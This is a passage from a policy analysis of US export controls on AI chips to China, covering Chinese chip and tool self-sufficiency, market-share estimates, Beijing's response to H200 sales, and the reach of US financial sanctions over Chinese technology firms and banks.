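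Meituan's chips may also have been partly made outside China. Meituan said that they had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which suggests they were Huawei's older Ascend 910B or something similar. TSMC made much of the silicon for Huawei's chips of that period. If Meituan used 910Bs, LongCat shows that Chinese engineers can manage a very large training run on Huawei's designs, but not that Chinese factories could have supplied the chips.

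Cunningham also estimates that a cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could finish the final training run for a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, while 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could theoretically do it in about five. The final run may be only a fifth of the project's total computation. At that share, the whole project would occupy the Huawei cluster for about eight months and the Nvidia cluster for less than one. A company with Huawei chips could build the model, but its researchers could test far fewer ideas in the same time.

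### Why compute may matter more from now on

When AI laboratories mostly trained models, they needed their chips in bursts. Now they also have to serve large numbers of users and run agents that work for hours, which leaves fewer chips for research. Training agents takes more compute too, because the model has to attempt the same kind of task many times in simulated software and learn from the results. 祁 thinks this growing demand for compute will hurt Chinese companies even if they keep making pre-training cheaper.

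Automated research could matter most, because it lets companies use extra chips to do the work of extra researchers. CFR suggested in the spring that this might already be widening the gap between American and Chinese models. 祁 adds that American companies are trying to stop outsiders from learning from their best models while using those models more in their own laboratories. In the past, a stronger Claude could also help Chinese companies, which could train their own models on its outputs. If Anthropic blocks this practice, known as distillation, a stronger Claude will mainly help Anthropic. But 祁 concedes that there isn't yet enough evidence of a lasting difference in the speed of research.

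The effect may be smaller than this. Huawei's chips compare best with Nvidia's when running finished models. Much of the training of agents is similar work, since it mostly consists of generating attempts, which separate groups of chips can do without fast connections between them. So the new demands increase China's need for compute but shift it towards work that Chinese chips can do.

Serving users may also take less computing power than it seems. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips running mainly DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day, while DeepSeek's paying customers needed only 3 to 10 trillion. The demand estimate excludes DeepSeek's free chat service, and wider use of agents could raise demand quickly. Still, in the autumn DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a platform that offers models from many companies, despite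 a shortage of chips.

### What to watch in 2027

If the case for tighter controls is right, the Chinese lag should grow, but perhaps not by much in one year. If the lag is seven months at the end of 2026 and grows steadily to 12 months by the end of 2028, the low end of what Anthropic hopes for, it would be about nine and a half months at the end of 2027. That increase would be hard to tell from an ordinary fluctuation. Steady growth to 24 months by the end of 2028 would instead put the lag at about 15 and a half months at the end of 2027, which is longer than any gap Epoch AI has recorded since 2023 and would be hard to attribute to fluctuation.

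The opposite view would gain support if Chinese models stayed four to eight months behind American ones through 2027 while America's advantage in compute grew and American companies blocked most distillation. That support would be much weaker if the smuggling and renting of American chips continued, because China would then have kept up partly by using American compute.

An earlier test is when a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. Extending the trend up to July, scaling01 predicted that this would happen around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with a range from late December to mid-June. If no Chinese model has done so by the summer, Chinese progress has probably slowed. That alone wouldn't show that chips were the cause, because the November rule on remote access and the campaign against distillation began within a few months of each other,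 and both should slow Chinese laboratories. Comparing Chinese companies with very different amounts of compute could help separate the two effects. If Alibaba and ByteDance keep up while startups fall behind, a shortage of chips or money is the likelier explanation. If they all fall behind, distillation probably mattered more than the Chinese companies admit.

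## Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Export controls give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise buy American chips, and critics argue that this will make the controls stop working sooner. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or Cambricon, which then earn money and experience they can use to improve their chips. The Chinese government also has more reason to spend on chip factories now that it has seen Washington cut off the supply. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that speeding up Chinese self-sufficiency has been the controls' main effect.

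The controls have sped up Chinese self-sufficiency only if China is making more chips, or better machines for making them, than it would have without them. High spending and rising sales of Chinese chips don't prove that, because China might have had both anyway.

### The money came first and the customers came later

China began its biggest push to build a chip industry in 2014 and 2015, at least seven years before the controls of October 2022. CSIS estimates public spending since the push began at about $150 billion, nearly three times what the American CHIPS Act of 2022 authorised. The industrial plan Made in China 2025 called for Chinese companies to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30%. So the state already had reasons to spend before the controls, and China still missed its target after three years of them.

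Before the controls, the state lacked willing customers for Chinese chips and tools. Officials had pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, but they mostly resisted because foreign chips were better. This held back the whole industry, because chipmakers and toolmakers learn from their customers. A factory that runs a new etching machine finds its faults, and the maker fixes them in the next version. The controls gave factories a reason to tolerate those faults, because they might not be able to buy the foreign machine the next year.

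Sales of chipmaking machines show the change most clearly. Before the controls, Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15% of their home market despite years of subsidies. They had 25% by 2024 and 35% by 2025, above the plan's target of 30%. Their share was 40% in etching and thin-film deposition. American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales in China were still growing, but far more slowly than they would have been if Chinese factories weren't replacing their machines.

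Most of these gains are probably in equipment for older kinds of chips. The Chinese toolmaker Naura, for example, reportedly supplies 60% of the furnaces that SMIC uses for certain steps in making 28-nanometre chips. Chinese factories could generally still buy American machines for this work. If they chose Naura out of caution, fear of future controls shifted orders even for goods that Washington hadn't restricted. But better furnaces for 28-nanometre chips do little to relieve the shortage of lithography machines for 7-nanometre chips.

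Older chips also provide the best evidence that much of China's progress toward self-sufficiency would have happened without the controls. China's capacity to make them grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and is now about half of the world's total, even though Washington left most of that business unrestricted. Subsidies and a huge home market were enough to drive the growth where Chinese companies could buy the machines they needed.

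The controls' effect on government policy is harder to determine. In 2023 the Communist Party set up a Central Science and Technology Commission under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. Ding also runs the group that funds research on "bottleneck technologies", according to Barath Harithas of CSIS. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Both steps followed the 2022 controls, but Beijing had also reorganised its science ministry in 2018, and American action against Huawei had alarmed it well before 2022. The controls probably changed Chinese companies' purchases more than they changed government spending.

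### Orders and earnings

Chinese companies have moved orders for AI chips from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Alibaba's T-Head had 7% of the market and Cambricon 5%. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more than a year earlier.

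Huawei's growth looks less dramatic over a shorter period. It shipped about 812,000 chips in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*, so it must have shipped roughly 500,000 in the second half. The 572,000 it shipped in the next six months was perhaps 15% more.

Earnings have risen even faster than orders, though the controls explain only part of the rise. Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, reports that revenue at the memory maker CXMT was about seven times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. CXMT's chief executive credited more capacity, faster production and higher prices during a memory shortage that began in 2025. CXMT can't have expanded its factories sevenfold in a year, so higher prices must account for much of the increase. AI companies worldwide have been driving those prices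 up, so CXMT would have profited from the shortage even without American controls.

The controls have more to do with the results at Moore Threads and MetaX, two Chinese designers of AI chips that compete directly with Nvidia. Moore Threads' revenue was almost 19 times as high as a year earlier, and MetaX's nearly five times. But each company took in only about $230 million, or about 0.25% of the quarterly revenue of Nvidia's data-centre business.

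SMIC's net profit more than doubled, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). Chinese customers provided 90.8% of its revenue, and its factories were running close to full. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, described an industry view that chipmaking capacity will be severely short in 2027 and stay short until at least the middle of 2028. If SMIC is already full, more orders can't get it to produce many more chips this year, but they can lead it to raise prices or give AI chips some of the capacity it now uses for phones.

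Whatever the cause of these profits, Chinese chipmakers can spend them on new factories and research. Such investment is the most plausible way the controls could shorten the time they remain effective, but it takes years to produce results, and chipmakers have to spend much of the money on machines that China still struggles to buy or build.

### Why a rising share can mislead

Forecasts of Chinese companies' share of China's AI chip market vary widely, even when they come from the same research firm. TrendForce's forecast went from 50% in June (Deng 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*) to 90% in August (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

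| Source | Period | Chinese companies' share |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | 2025 | 41% |
| TrendForce, June 2026 | 2025 | 66% |
| TrendForce, quoted by CSIS | 2026 forecast | 50% |
| TrendForce, June 2026 | 2026 forecast | 79% |
| TrendForce, August 2026 | Forecast | 90% |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | At most 66% |

IDC's and TrendForce's figures for 2025 differ by 25 percentage points even though the year is over, so the two firms must be counting different things. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC doesn't say which products make up Nvidia's 34%, or whether they include banned chips such as the B200 and B300. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to Chinese customers in that half-year. The 678,000 chips may therefore be a mix of smuggled chips, old stock and weaker cards that need no licence.

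The main problem, which better counting wouldn't solve, is that a share doesn't measure the total. Suppose China buys 60 American chips a year and makes 40. If Washington stops the sales and Chinese factories make no more than before, the Chinese share rises from 40% to 100%, and China could truthfully be called self-sufficient even though its supply has fallen by 60%.

Something similar but milder happened in 2026. IDC's figures imply that China received about 2 million AI chips in the first half of the year, the same as in an average half of 2025. Nvidia's rivals, nearly all of them Chinese, increased their share from 45% to 66%. If they had shipped no more than in an average half of 2025, Nvidia's decline would still have raised their share to 57%. So roughly half the gain came from Nvidia shipping less, and the rest from its rivals shipping more. Their shipments rose from about 900,000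 chips to 1.3 million, which only made up for Nvidia's decline.

Meanwhile, demand kept growing. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier. More expensive memory would have raised the price somewhat in any country, but buyers with a good Chinese substitute wouldn't pay three times as much for a chip that Nvidia has since replaced.

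Zhang cites a Chinese estimate that puts China's share of the world's supply of AI chips at 6% and its share of demand at 20 to 30%. On those figures, Chinese designers would meet only 20 to 30% of Chinese demand even if they sold every chip at home. That result depends on a guess about demand and seems to be based on the value of chips rather than their number. But it is a better measure of self-sufficiency than a share of the chips that happened to be available.

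### What Beijing did when Washington allowed sales

Washington has twice reopened the Chinese market to Nvidia, but the customers who switched to Huawei have not gone back. This suggests that American controls were not the only reason they switched.

After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia had said it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that October, but it sold about $50 million. Washington was partly responsible for the shortfall because it hadn't yet written rules for collecting its promised share of the revenue.

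The US government was pushing H200 sales to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that in July 2026, seven months after Trump cleared the chip, Kessler told Congress that only a "trivial" number had been shipped.

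Beijing then eased its restrictions slightly. That month, according to a report AsiaOne cites, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, at most about a quarter of what the American licences allowed. Officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for running models. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

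Beijing thus bought American chips for the job Chinese chips do worst and reserved the other job for Chinese suppliers. It was also more willing to let in the H200 than the much weaker H20. The policy looks like ordinary protection of a young industry, with exceptions where Chinese chips aren't good enough.

Nvidia gave no reason when it stopped shipping H200s in November. Its chair, Harvey Jones, said only that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Beijing, Washington or the company's own scandal could have caused the halt.

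This is mostly bad news for the engagement school. Sacks expected H200 sales to take revenue from Huawei, but Beijing itself now protects Huawei's market, and Washington can't remove that protection by lifting American controls. Chinese companies still want American chips, however, which gives the school's case some support. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the American rules, worth over $35 billion at list prices. That is more than all the AI chips IDC counted in China in the first half of the year. If Beijing let the cards in, Chinese chipmakers' share of the market could collapse within months.

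The decoupling school can argue that ending the controls wouldn't end China's drive for self-sufficiency, but not that the controls never caused any of it. China had been under controls for more than three years when Washington offered the H200, so the episode shows how it responds to a supplier that has already cut it off, not what it would have done if the controls had never begun. The chips Beijing did let in were also for training, the use that supporters of denial most want to prevent. An allowance of 200,000 H200s would provide about 20 times as much computing power as the Huawei chips DeepSeek was reportedly given.

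### How people in China describe it

Chinese authorities have expressed their policy mainly through orders and targets. In January 2026 Zhejiang Province set a goal of designing and making chips at 7 to 3 nanometres within five years, following similar efforts in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Beijing has drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of AI data centres in which 80% of the chips would be Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware. CSIS reports that the government wants companies to avoid American AI chips "unless absolutely necessary". It quotes an unnamed commentator who argues that escaping the "chokehold" is "more important in the long run than making any temporary advances".

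A government that expects Washington to cut off its chip supply again may sensibly accept slower AI progress now in return for a supply it controls later. This choice also means that Beijing is causing part of the chip shortage itself.

State media make a stronger claim. Xiang Ligang told the Global Times that "China's self-reliant substitution is an unstoppable trend" whether Washington tightens or eases its controls, and that the gap with the world's best chipmakers was "no longer wide", as Ma reports. Five days later, Zhang wrote in the same newspaper that tighter American controls were accelerating the drive for self-sufficiency. Both claims can be true only if the controls affect how soon China becomes self-sufficient but not whether it does, and in that case Washington's choice still matters a good deal.

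People closer to the industry are more measured. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Zhang that Chinese chips now had to do more than replace foreign ones. They also had to compete on cost, delivery and how well they worked together in large systems. In July the computer maker Sugon switched on a system that it says can support over 100,000 Chinese AI cards. But the analysts in Zhang's article concede that the best Chinese chips and their software still lag, and that shortages of high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and factory capacity limit how many chips companies can ship. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) finds the same split in the market.

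### Controls on chips and controls on machines

Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking machines have opposite effects on Huawei, though CSIS treats them as one policy. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, but a ban on the machines SMIC needs stops SMIC from making enough chips for them.

Banning only the chips would have been close to an ideal industrial policy for China, because it would have given Huawei a protected market and left SMIC free to buy the equipment to supply it. If Washington had banned only the equipment, Huawei would have been short of chips and had to compete with Nvidia. Washington banned both, so Huawei has more willing customers than it can serve. CSIS itself says the equipment controls have kept China from making chips more advanced than 7 nanometres.

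Even when chip factories are full, extra demand can speed up improvements to Huawei's software. Programmers who have to use Huawei's chips find and fix faults in the software, which doesn't require lithography machines. Their fixes permanently remove part of the reason they stayed with Nvidia. This is probably the most lasting damage that chip controls do to American leverage.

Machine controls can backfire as well, by protecting Chinese toolmakers from foreign competition. The toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 25% to 35% in a year. This is a more serious warning for Washington than Huawei's gains, because the controls on chips can't last long after China has its own machines. So far, progress has been greatest in the machines that are easiest to make. In November Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's leading lithography company, showed a model of a new machine and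 said several units had together helped process more than 10 million wafers in Chinese factories. But it is a "dry" machine, an older kind than the immersion machines SMIC needs for its best chips.

Without export controls on chipmaking machines, China would probably make more AI chips today but be less self-sufficient, because it would make them on Dutch, Japanese and American equipment. Washington would have kept the power to cut off parts and servicing later. With the controls, China makes fewer chips and is learning to build the equipment itself. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends, as in Ding's argument, on when AI becomes decisive.

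Suppose, to invent some dates, that China could meet its own demand for AI chips by 2042 without the controls and by 2036 with them. This six-year speedup makes no difference if AI becomes decisive in 2030, because China would still need American chips in either case, or in 2045, because China would already be self-sufficient. It hurts the United States only if AI becomes decisive between 2036 and 2042.

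Nobody knows the real dates, but the size of that gap depends mainly on how much sooner China gets its own advanced machines. If SMIC began using Chinese immersion machines for routine production in 2027, that would be much stronger evidence than another jump in Huawei's market share that the controls were shortening the time they would remain effective.

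## What financial sanctions can do to Chinese technology firms

Better Chinese chips and lithography machines would weaken American export controls but not American power over dollar payments. If Washington could use that power to hold back Huawei or SMIC, it might still have leverage after its chip controls stopped working. Sanctions can make it very hard for a Chinese technology company to deal with foreigners, but they do much less to a company whose suppliers and customers are mostly Chinese. Four years of export controls have pushed Huawei and SMIC towards becoming such companies.

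### How a dollar payment crosses New York

Suppose a server maker in Shenzhen owes $10 million to a Malaysian supplier of power units. The server maker's Shenzhen bank sends an instruction to its correspondent bank in New York over SWIFT, a messaging network owned by the world's banks and run from Belgium. SWIFT carries only the instruction. The money moves when the correspondent takes $10 million from the Shenzhen bank's account and pays it to the New York correspondent of the supplier's bank.

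The New York banks settle with each other through CHIPS, which takes deposits from its members in advance and offsets the payments they owe one another during the day. If one bank owes another $10 million and is due $9 million back, CHIPS can settle both payments by moving $1 million. A bank that lost SWIFT could still send instructions some other way, though slowly and with more mistakes, but a bank that loses its New York account can't make the payment at all unless another bank makes it on its behalf.

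Because American law applies in New York, both correspondent banks check the names in each payment against the sanctions lists. They must stop a payment that involves a listed company, even though the buyer, the supplier and their banks are all in Asia. OODA Loop's *What to Know About How Iran Uses China’s Currency* points out that Washington can also monitor payments that pass through New York. SWIFT is subject to Belgian and European law, so Washington can get a bank removed from it only with European help or by threatening SWIFT itself.

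The banks in Shenzhen and Malaysia are mostly outside American jurisdiction, but American prosecutors can charge a foreigner who tricks a bank into breaking sanctions by clearing payments through New York. They charged Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, whom Canadian police arrested at America's request in 2018. Prosecutors accused her of misleading HSBC about a Huawei affiliate's business in Iran, which led the bank to clear the affiliate's dollar payments through the United States. She returned to China in 2021 after reaching a deal with the prosecutors.

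### Blocking sanctions and secondary sanctions

The Treasury keeps a list of people and companies under blocking sanctions. Americans who hold a listed company's property must freeze it, and they need a licence to do business with the company. The same rules apply to any firm that is at least half owned by listed parties. If the Treasury listed the Shenzhen server maker, the first New York bank would freeze the $10 million and the Malaysian supplier would go unpaid.

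The Commerce Department's Entity List, which includes Huawei, SMIC and now Megaspeed, is much milder because it restricts what those companies can buy but lets them hold dollars and pay with them.

Blocking a company doesn't by itself stop a Chinese bank from making yuan payments for it. Secondary sanctions are meant to do that by penalising foreign banks and firms that deal with a sanctioned party, even when no American or dollar is involved. The Treasury can block the foreign bank outright or take away its correspondent accounts.

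In August 2026 the Treasury proposed to cut off five United Arab Emirates branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian bank, from accounts at American banks. It said that more than 100 suspected Iranian front companies had moved about $1.8 billion through the branches in two and a half years. *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, sets out the terms. American banks would have to close any accounts they held for the branches, try to refuse payments that other foreign banks sent on the branches' behalf, and check their foreign customers for such payments. Without the last two requirements, the branches could keep using dollars through another bank willing to send payments for them.

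### How Chinese banks behave under threat

China and Russia now settle most of their trade in yuan and roubles, but this has not fully protected it from American financial sanctions. In late 2023 the United States widened its secondary sanctions to cover foreign banks that help Russia's war economy. In June 2026 Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior executive at Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, was still complaining about payments to China. He said they had to pass through more intermediary banks, which often rejected them without a detailed explanation (Sylvia Ma, 2026, *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits*).

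The threat of losing dollar access can affect even payments made in other currencies. A Chinese bank that handles a yuan payment involving Russia earns a small fee but risks its whole dollar business. The threat has made trade between China and Russia slower and more expensive but hasn't stopped it. The two countries still traded more than $200 billion of goods in 2025.

Chinese payments for Iranian oil follow a similar pattern. American sanctions have discouraged large banks from handling them directly, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so the payments often go in yuan through mid-sized Chinese banks with little connection to the dollar system. In 2012, the Treasury cut one Chinese bank, the Bank of Kunlun, off from American correspondent accounts for its Iranian business. (*Washington Just Handed China the One Thing* (Ehsan, 2026) describes this as a cut-off from SWIFT, which is a different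 penalty.) Kunlun survived and continued to handle trade with Iran in other currencies.

Both cases involve customers that large Chinese banks could lose with little harm to themselves. The cases are good evidence that the banks would drop a small company that sells parts to Russia, but weaker evidence that they would drop Huawei, a major customer that Beijing wants to protect.

### The threat of August 2026

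Washington threatened Chinese banks over Iran, with which it was at war, for much of 2026. In April Bessent said the Treasury had written to two Chinese banks, which he didn't name, warning of secondary sanctions "if we can prove there is Iranian money flowing through your accounts" (Bloomberg, *Bessent Says Chinese Banks Warned About Iran Sanctions Risk*, 2026). GDN Online, citing Reuters, describes letters to China, Hong Kong, the Emirates and Oman that named banks. Later that month the Treasury directed banks to avoid China's "teapots", the independent refineries that process much of its Iranian oil (Eleanor Mueller, *Treasury directs banks to steer clear of China's 'teapot' refineries*, 2026).

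On 24 August Bessent launched a wider campaign, warning that anyone who laundered money or evaded sanctions for Iran risked losing access to the American financial system. When reporters asked whether that included Chinese banks, he answered that no country was out of reach and that those who helped turn Iranian oil into money "will be targeted" (Lawder and Pamuk, *US threatens countries doing business with Iran*, Reuters, 2026).

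The Treasury sanctioned nearly 60 people, companies and ships that day, but none of the Chinese banks it suspected. Bessent explained the delay in larger penalties by asking, "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?" The Chinese technology companies on the list were tiny. The Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* names Shenzhen Sweet Ocean, a dealer in test instruments, and several Hong Kong firms that had each sent tens of thousands of dollars to its network.

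Banks elsewhere fared worse. The proposal against Banque Misr's branches, which Bessent said had "decided to find out the hard way", came four days later (US Treasury's *Iran’s Access to UAE Banks Targeted Under Operation Economic Outcast*). The Treasury also blocked a Turkish bank, Golden Global, for handling tens of millions of dollars for Iran's Revolutionary Guards (US Treasury's *Treasury Severs Iranian Regime’s Financial Lifelines in Türkiye*).

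Bessent instead arranged to talk with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng about Iran's financial ties before Xi's visit to Washington in late September (Fitzgerald, *Bessent to hold talks with China on Iran financial ties*, 2026). A month after the threat, the United States had still not sanctioned a Chinese bank. The analyst Jennifer Welch called sanctioning one "the last line to cross" (Eleanor Mueller, *Trump skirts last Iran lever ahead of Xi visit*, 2026). In October the Treasury sanctioned an Iraqi bank, Iranian offshore banks and a Hong Kong front company (IANS, *US sanctions Hong Kong, Dubai-linked networks in fresh Iran squeeze*, 2026). In November it sanctioned Iranian exchange houses and more front companies (Xinhua, *U.S. imposes sanctions on shadow banking networks linked to Iran*, 2026). Neither report mentions a Chinese bank among the targets.

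Diplomacy explains part of this restraint. The two governments had a trade truce to protect, Xi was coming to Washington, and Beijing had warned that it would retaliate (China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against Washington’s Iran sanctions* (2026)).

It is also hard to tell whether the threat changed what Chinese banks did. An American naval blockade had reduced Chinese offers for Iranian oil before Bessent spoke, so the banks had fewer payments to refuse. Sun Yun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, expected Beijing to do just enough to look cooperative, such as buying less Iranian oil (ABC News' *Trump's new economic squeeze on Iran has a big challenge* (2026)).

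### Keeping American money out of Chinese technology

Washington can also restrict American investment in Chinese companies. Since January 2025 a Treasury rule has banned Americans from putting private money into Chinese companies that design or make advanced chips, or that train AI models using more than 10^25 operations. The rule also requires them to report investments in many smaller AI developers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual formula it would pass the limit after about 16 trillion tokens of training text. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on more than twice as many tokens. The ban therefore probably covers most of the Chinese laboratories that worry Washington. In December 2025 Congress put investment limits into law and told the Treasury to write new rules.

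The Treasury rule mostly exempts shares that trade on an exchange. For those, Washington has a separate blacklist of companies, including SMIC, whose shares and bonds Americans may not buy. In December 2021, the Treasury added SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, days before it was due to list in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the share sale, excluded American buyers, and still raised about $740 million before the end of the month, close to what it had planned.

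American listing rules give Washington even less leverage over Chinese chipmakers. Under a 2020 law, a foreign company can lose its listing on American exchanges if American inspectors can't examine its auditor for two years in a row. Beijing let the inspectors in during 2022, which made the threat less urgent. Chinese chip companies can also list in Shanghai instead, where Moore Threads raised about $1.1 billion in December 2025 despite being on the Entity List.

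Limits on American investment probably hurt young AI companies most, since an established firm like Alibaba can pay for its data centres from its own profits. American investors also bring contacts and advice, which a Chinese state fund can't easily replace. But China has plenty of savings, and its government wants to direct them into chips. Withholding American money therefore raises the cost of capital somewhat, but doesn't make it scarce the way high-bandwidth memory is.

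### Loans for data centres with Chinese tenants

The November rule on remote access has disrupted finance more quickly than any investment rule. Lenders had put more than $49 billion into Asia-Pacific data-centre companies since 2023, according to El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026). Chinese firms dominate Southeast Asia's market for rented computing power, as the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) notes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*.

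By 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, Citi and JPMorgan had added terms about American chip exports to a loan for Bridge Data Centres (Dina, 2026, *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*). Bridge belongs to the American investment firm Bain Capital and used to supply Megaspeed. A week later, Bloomberg reported trouble with four loans totalling $7.8 billion, but no cancellations (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*). The Chinese financial site 中财网 gives details in *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资* (2026).

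| Borrower | Loan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | Lenders delayed their checks |
| Aolani, Singapore | $480 million | Banks asked further questions |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | One bank dropped out |
| A data centre in Thailand | $300 million | A private credit fund withdrew |

DayOne, the largest supplier of data centres to ByteDance, also paused its plan to list in the United States.

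The rule licenses chips and doesn't regulate loans. But banks care about it because a data centre that can't get chips, or can't keep its Chinese tenants, may not earn enough rent to repay them. American export law also forbids knowingly financing an illegal sale. Some lenders now want to see the borrower's export licence before they release money for chips (The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026)). Others are weighing the risk that a borrower will never get one (AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026)). A bank that checked a borrower's tenants before lending billions might well have caught Megaspeed, which had almost no money of its own.

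The amounts are large enough to matter. Half of the $7.8 billion, if spent on Blackwell servers at $50,000 a chip, would buy 78,000 chips, or about 195,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate of what Chinese companies rent abroad. The actual number of chips could be much lower, because a loan to a company like Bridge may pay mainly for buildings and power.

The effect depends on the chip rule, though. Chinese banks could replace the missing loans but not the missing licences. If the Commerce Department starts granting licences freely, the foreign lenders will probably come back.

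### What sanctions could do to a chipmaker

When Alibaba buys an Ascend chip, it pays Huawei in yuan, and Huawei pays SMIC in yuan for making the chip. The banks settle these payments through the Chinese central bank's system, and no New York bank can stop them because none takes part.

Blocking sanctions would still do Huawei a lot of harm. It earned about 29% of its revenue outside China in 2024, much of it from phone companies that would be afraid to pay Huawei. SMIC has less to lose in sales, since Chinese customers provided about 91% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but it needs foreign machines, spare parts and chemicals. Export controls already cover many of the best machines. Secondary sanctions could reach further, because a Japanese chemicals company would have to choose between selling to SMIC and using the dollar, even if no export rule covered its product.

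| Activity | Exposure to financial sanctions |
|---|---|
| Buying foreign machines, parts and chemicals | High |
| Renting chips abroad | High |
| Selling abroad | High for Huawei, low for SMIC |
| Raising money | Low, because Chinese investors can replace American ones |
| Making chips in China and selling them there for yuan | Very low |

Financial sanctions could slow Chinese chipmaking most by disrupting purchases from foreign suppliers, but their effect would fade as Chinese suppliers replaced foreign ones. If China made its own lithography machines and chemicals, sanctions would do little to limit its chip production. Financial leverage over Chinese chipmakers may therefore not last much longer than export controls on chipmaking machines, even if the dollar stays dominant for decades.

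Chinese companies that use chips are more exposed to financial sanctions than those that make them. ByteDance has users, offices and rented data centres around the world, and Alibaba's shares trade in New York. Blocking sanctions on either company would hurt it badly, but they would also hurt American shareholders, advertisers and suppliers, which makes the threat less credible.

### Whether China's largest banks are too big to sanction

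To cut Huawei off from banking entirely, Washington would have to make Chinese banks stop serving it at home, and it could do that only by threatening their access to dollars. The biggest of these banks, ICBC, has more than $6 trillion in assets, roughly ten times what Lehman Brothers had when it collapsed in 2008. Blocking ICBC would freeze payments to exporters and importers worldwide, including American ones. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group says that removing a major Chinese bank from SWIFT would put heavy pressure on the yuan, which Beijing would find unacceptable (Arise TV's *US Sanctions Threat Puts Chinese Banks In Difficult Position Over Iran*).

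A smaller disruption in 2023 suggests how blocking sanctions on the Chinese bank ICBC could harm the market for American government bonds. Hackers disabled the computers of ICBC's securities unit in New York, which settled trades in those bonds. For a time the unit owed BNY Mellon $9 billion. The market coped partly because ICBC sent the unit money, which blocking sanctions would have prevented.

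So Bessent's remark about blowing up the financial system reasonably described the worst case, but the Treasury has milder options. It could act against one branch, as it proposed for Banque Misr in the Emirates, or give a bank's customers several months to move their business. American authorities can also fine a bank that is too big to block. In 2014 BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for putting sanctioned payments through New York.

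Large banks may also obey a threat that they think Washington will probably never carry out. Suppose a bank earns $1 million a year from a Russian customer and would lose $10 billion if the Treasury took away its dollar accounts. Even a one-in-1,000 chance of that would cost it $10 million on average, so it should drop the customer. Mid-sized banks that do little dollar business can keep such customers. Washington can safely sanction these banks but can't hurt them much, and it would be afraid to sanction the large banks that it could hurt badly.

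The large banks' caution has been enough to cause delays for Russian customers. Huawei would be much harder to cut off, because Beijing could order the banks to keep serving it or give the work to a bank with no dollar business, the role Kunlun played for Iran. If ICBC obeyed such an order, the Treasury would have to punish it or back down, and in 2026 the Treasury didn't sanction even the banks it suspected of helping a country America was at war with.

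## How fast China is reducing its exposure to the dollar

China is reducing its own exposure to the dollar without displacing the dollar elsewhere. It now settles about 30% of its goods trade in yuan, up from 13% in 2019, but the yuan's share of payments worldwide is lower than it was in 2024. Huawei can pay SMIC in yuan whatever Washington does. If it lost access to New York's banks, though, it would need companies and banks abroad to accept yuan so that it could pay its foreign suppliers.

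### What the indicators measure

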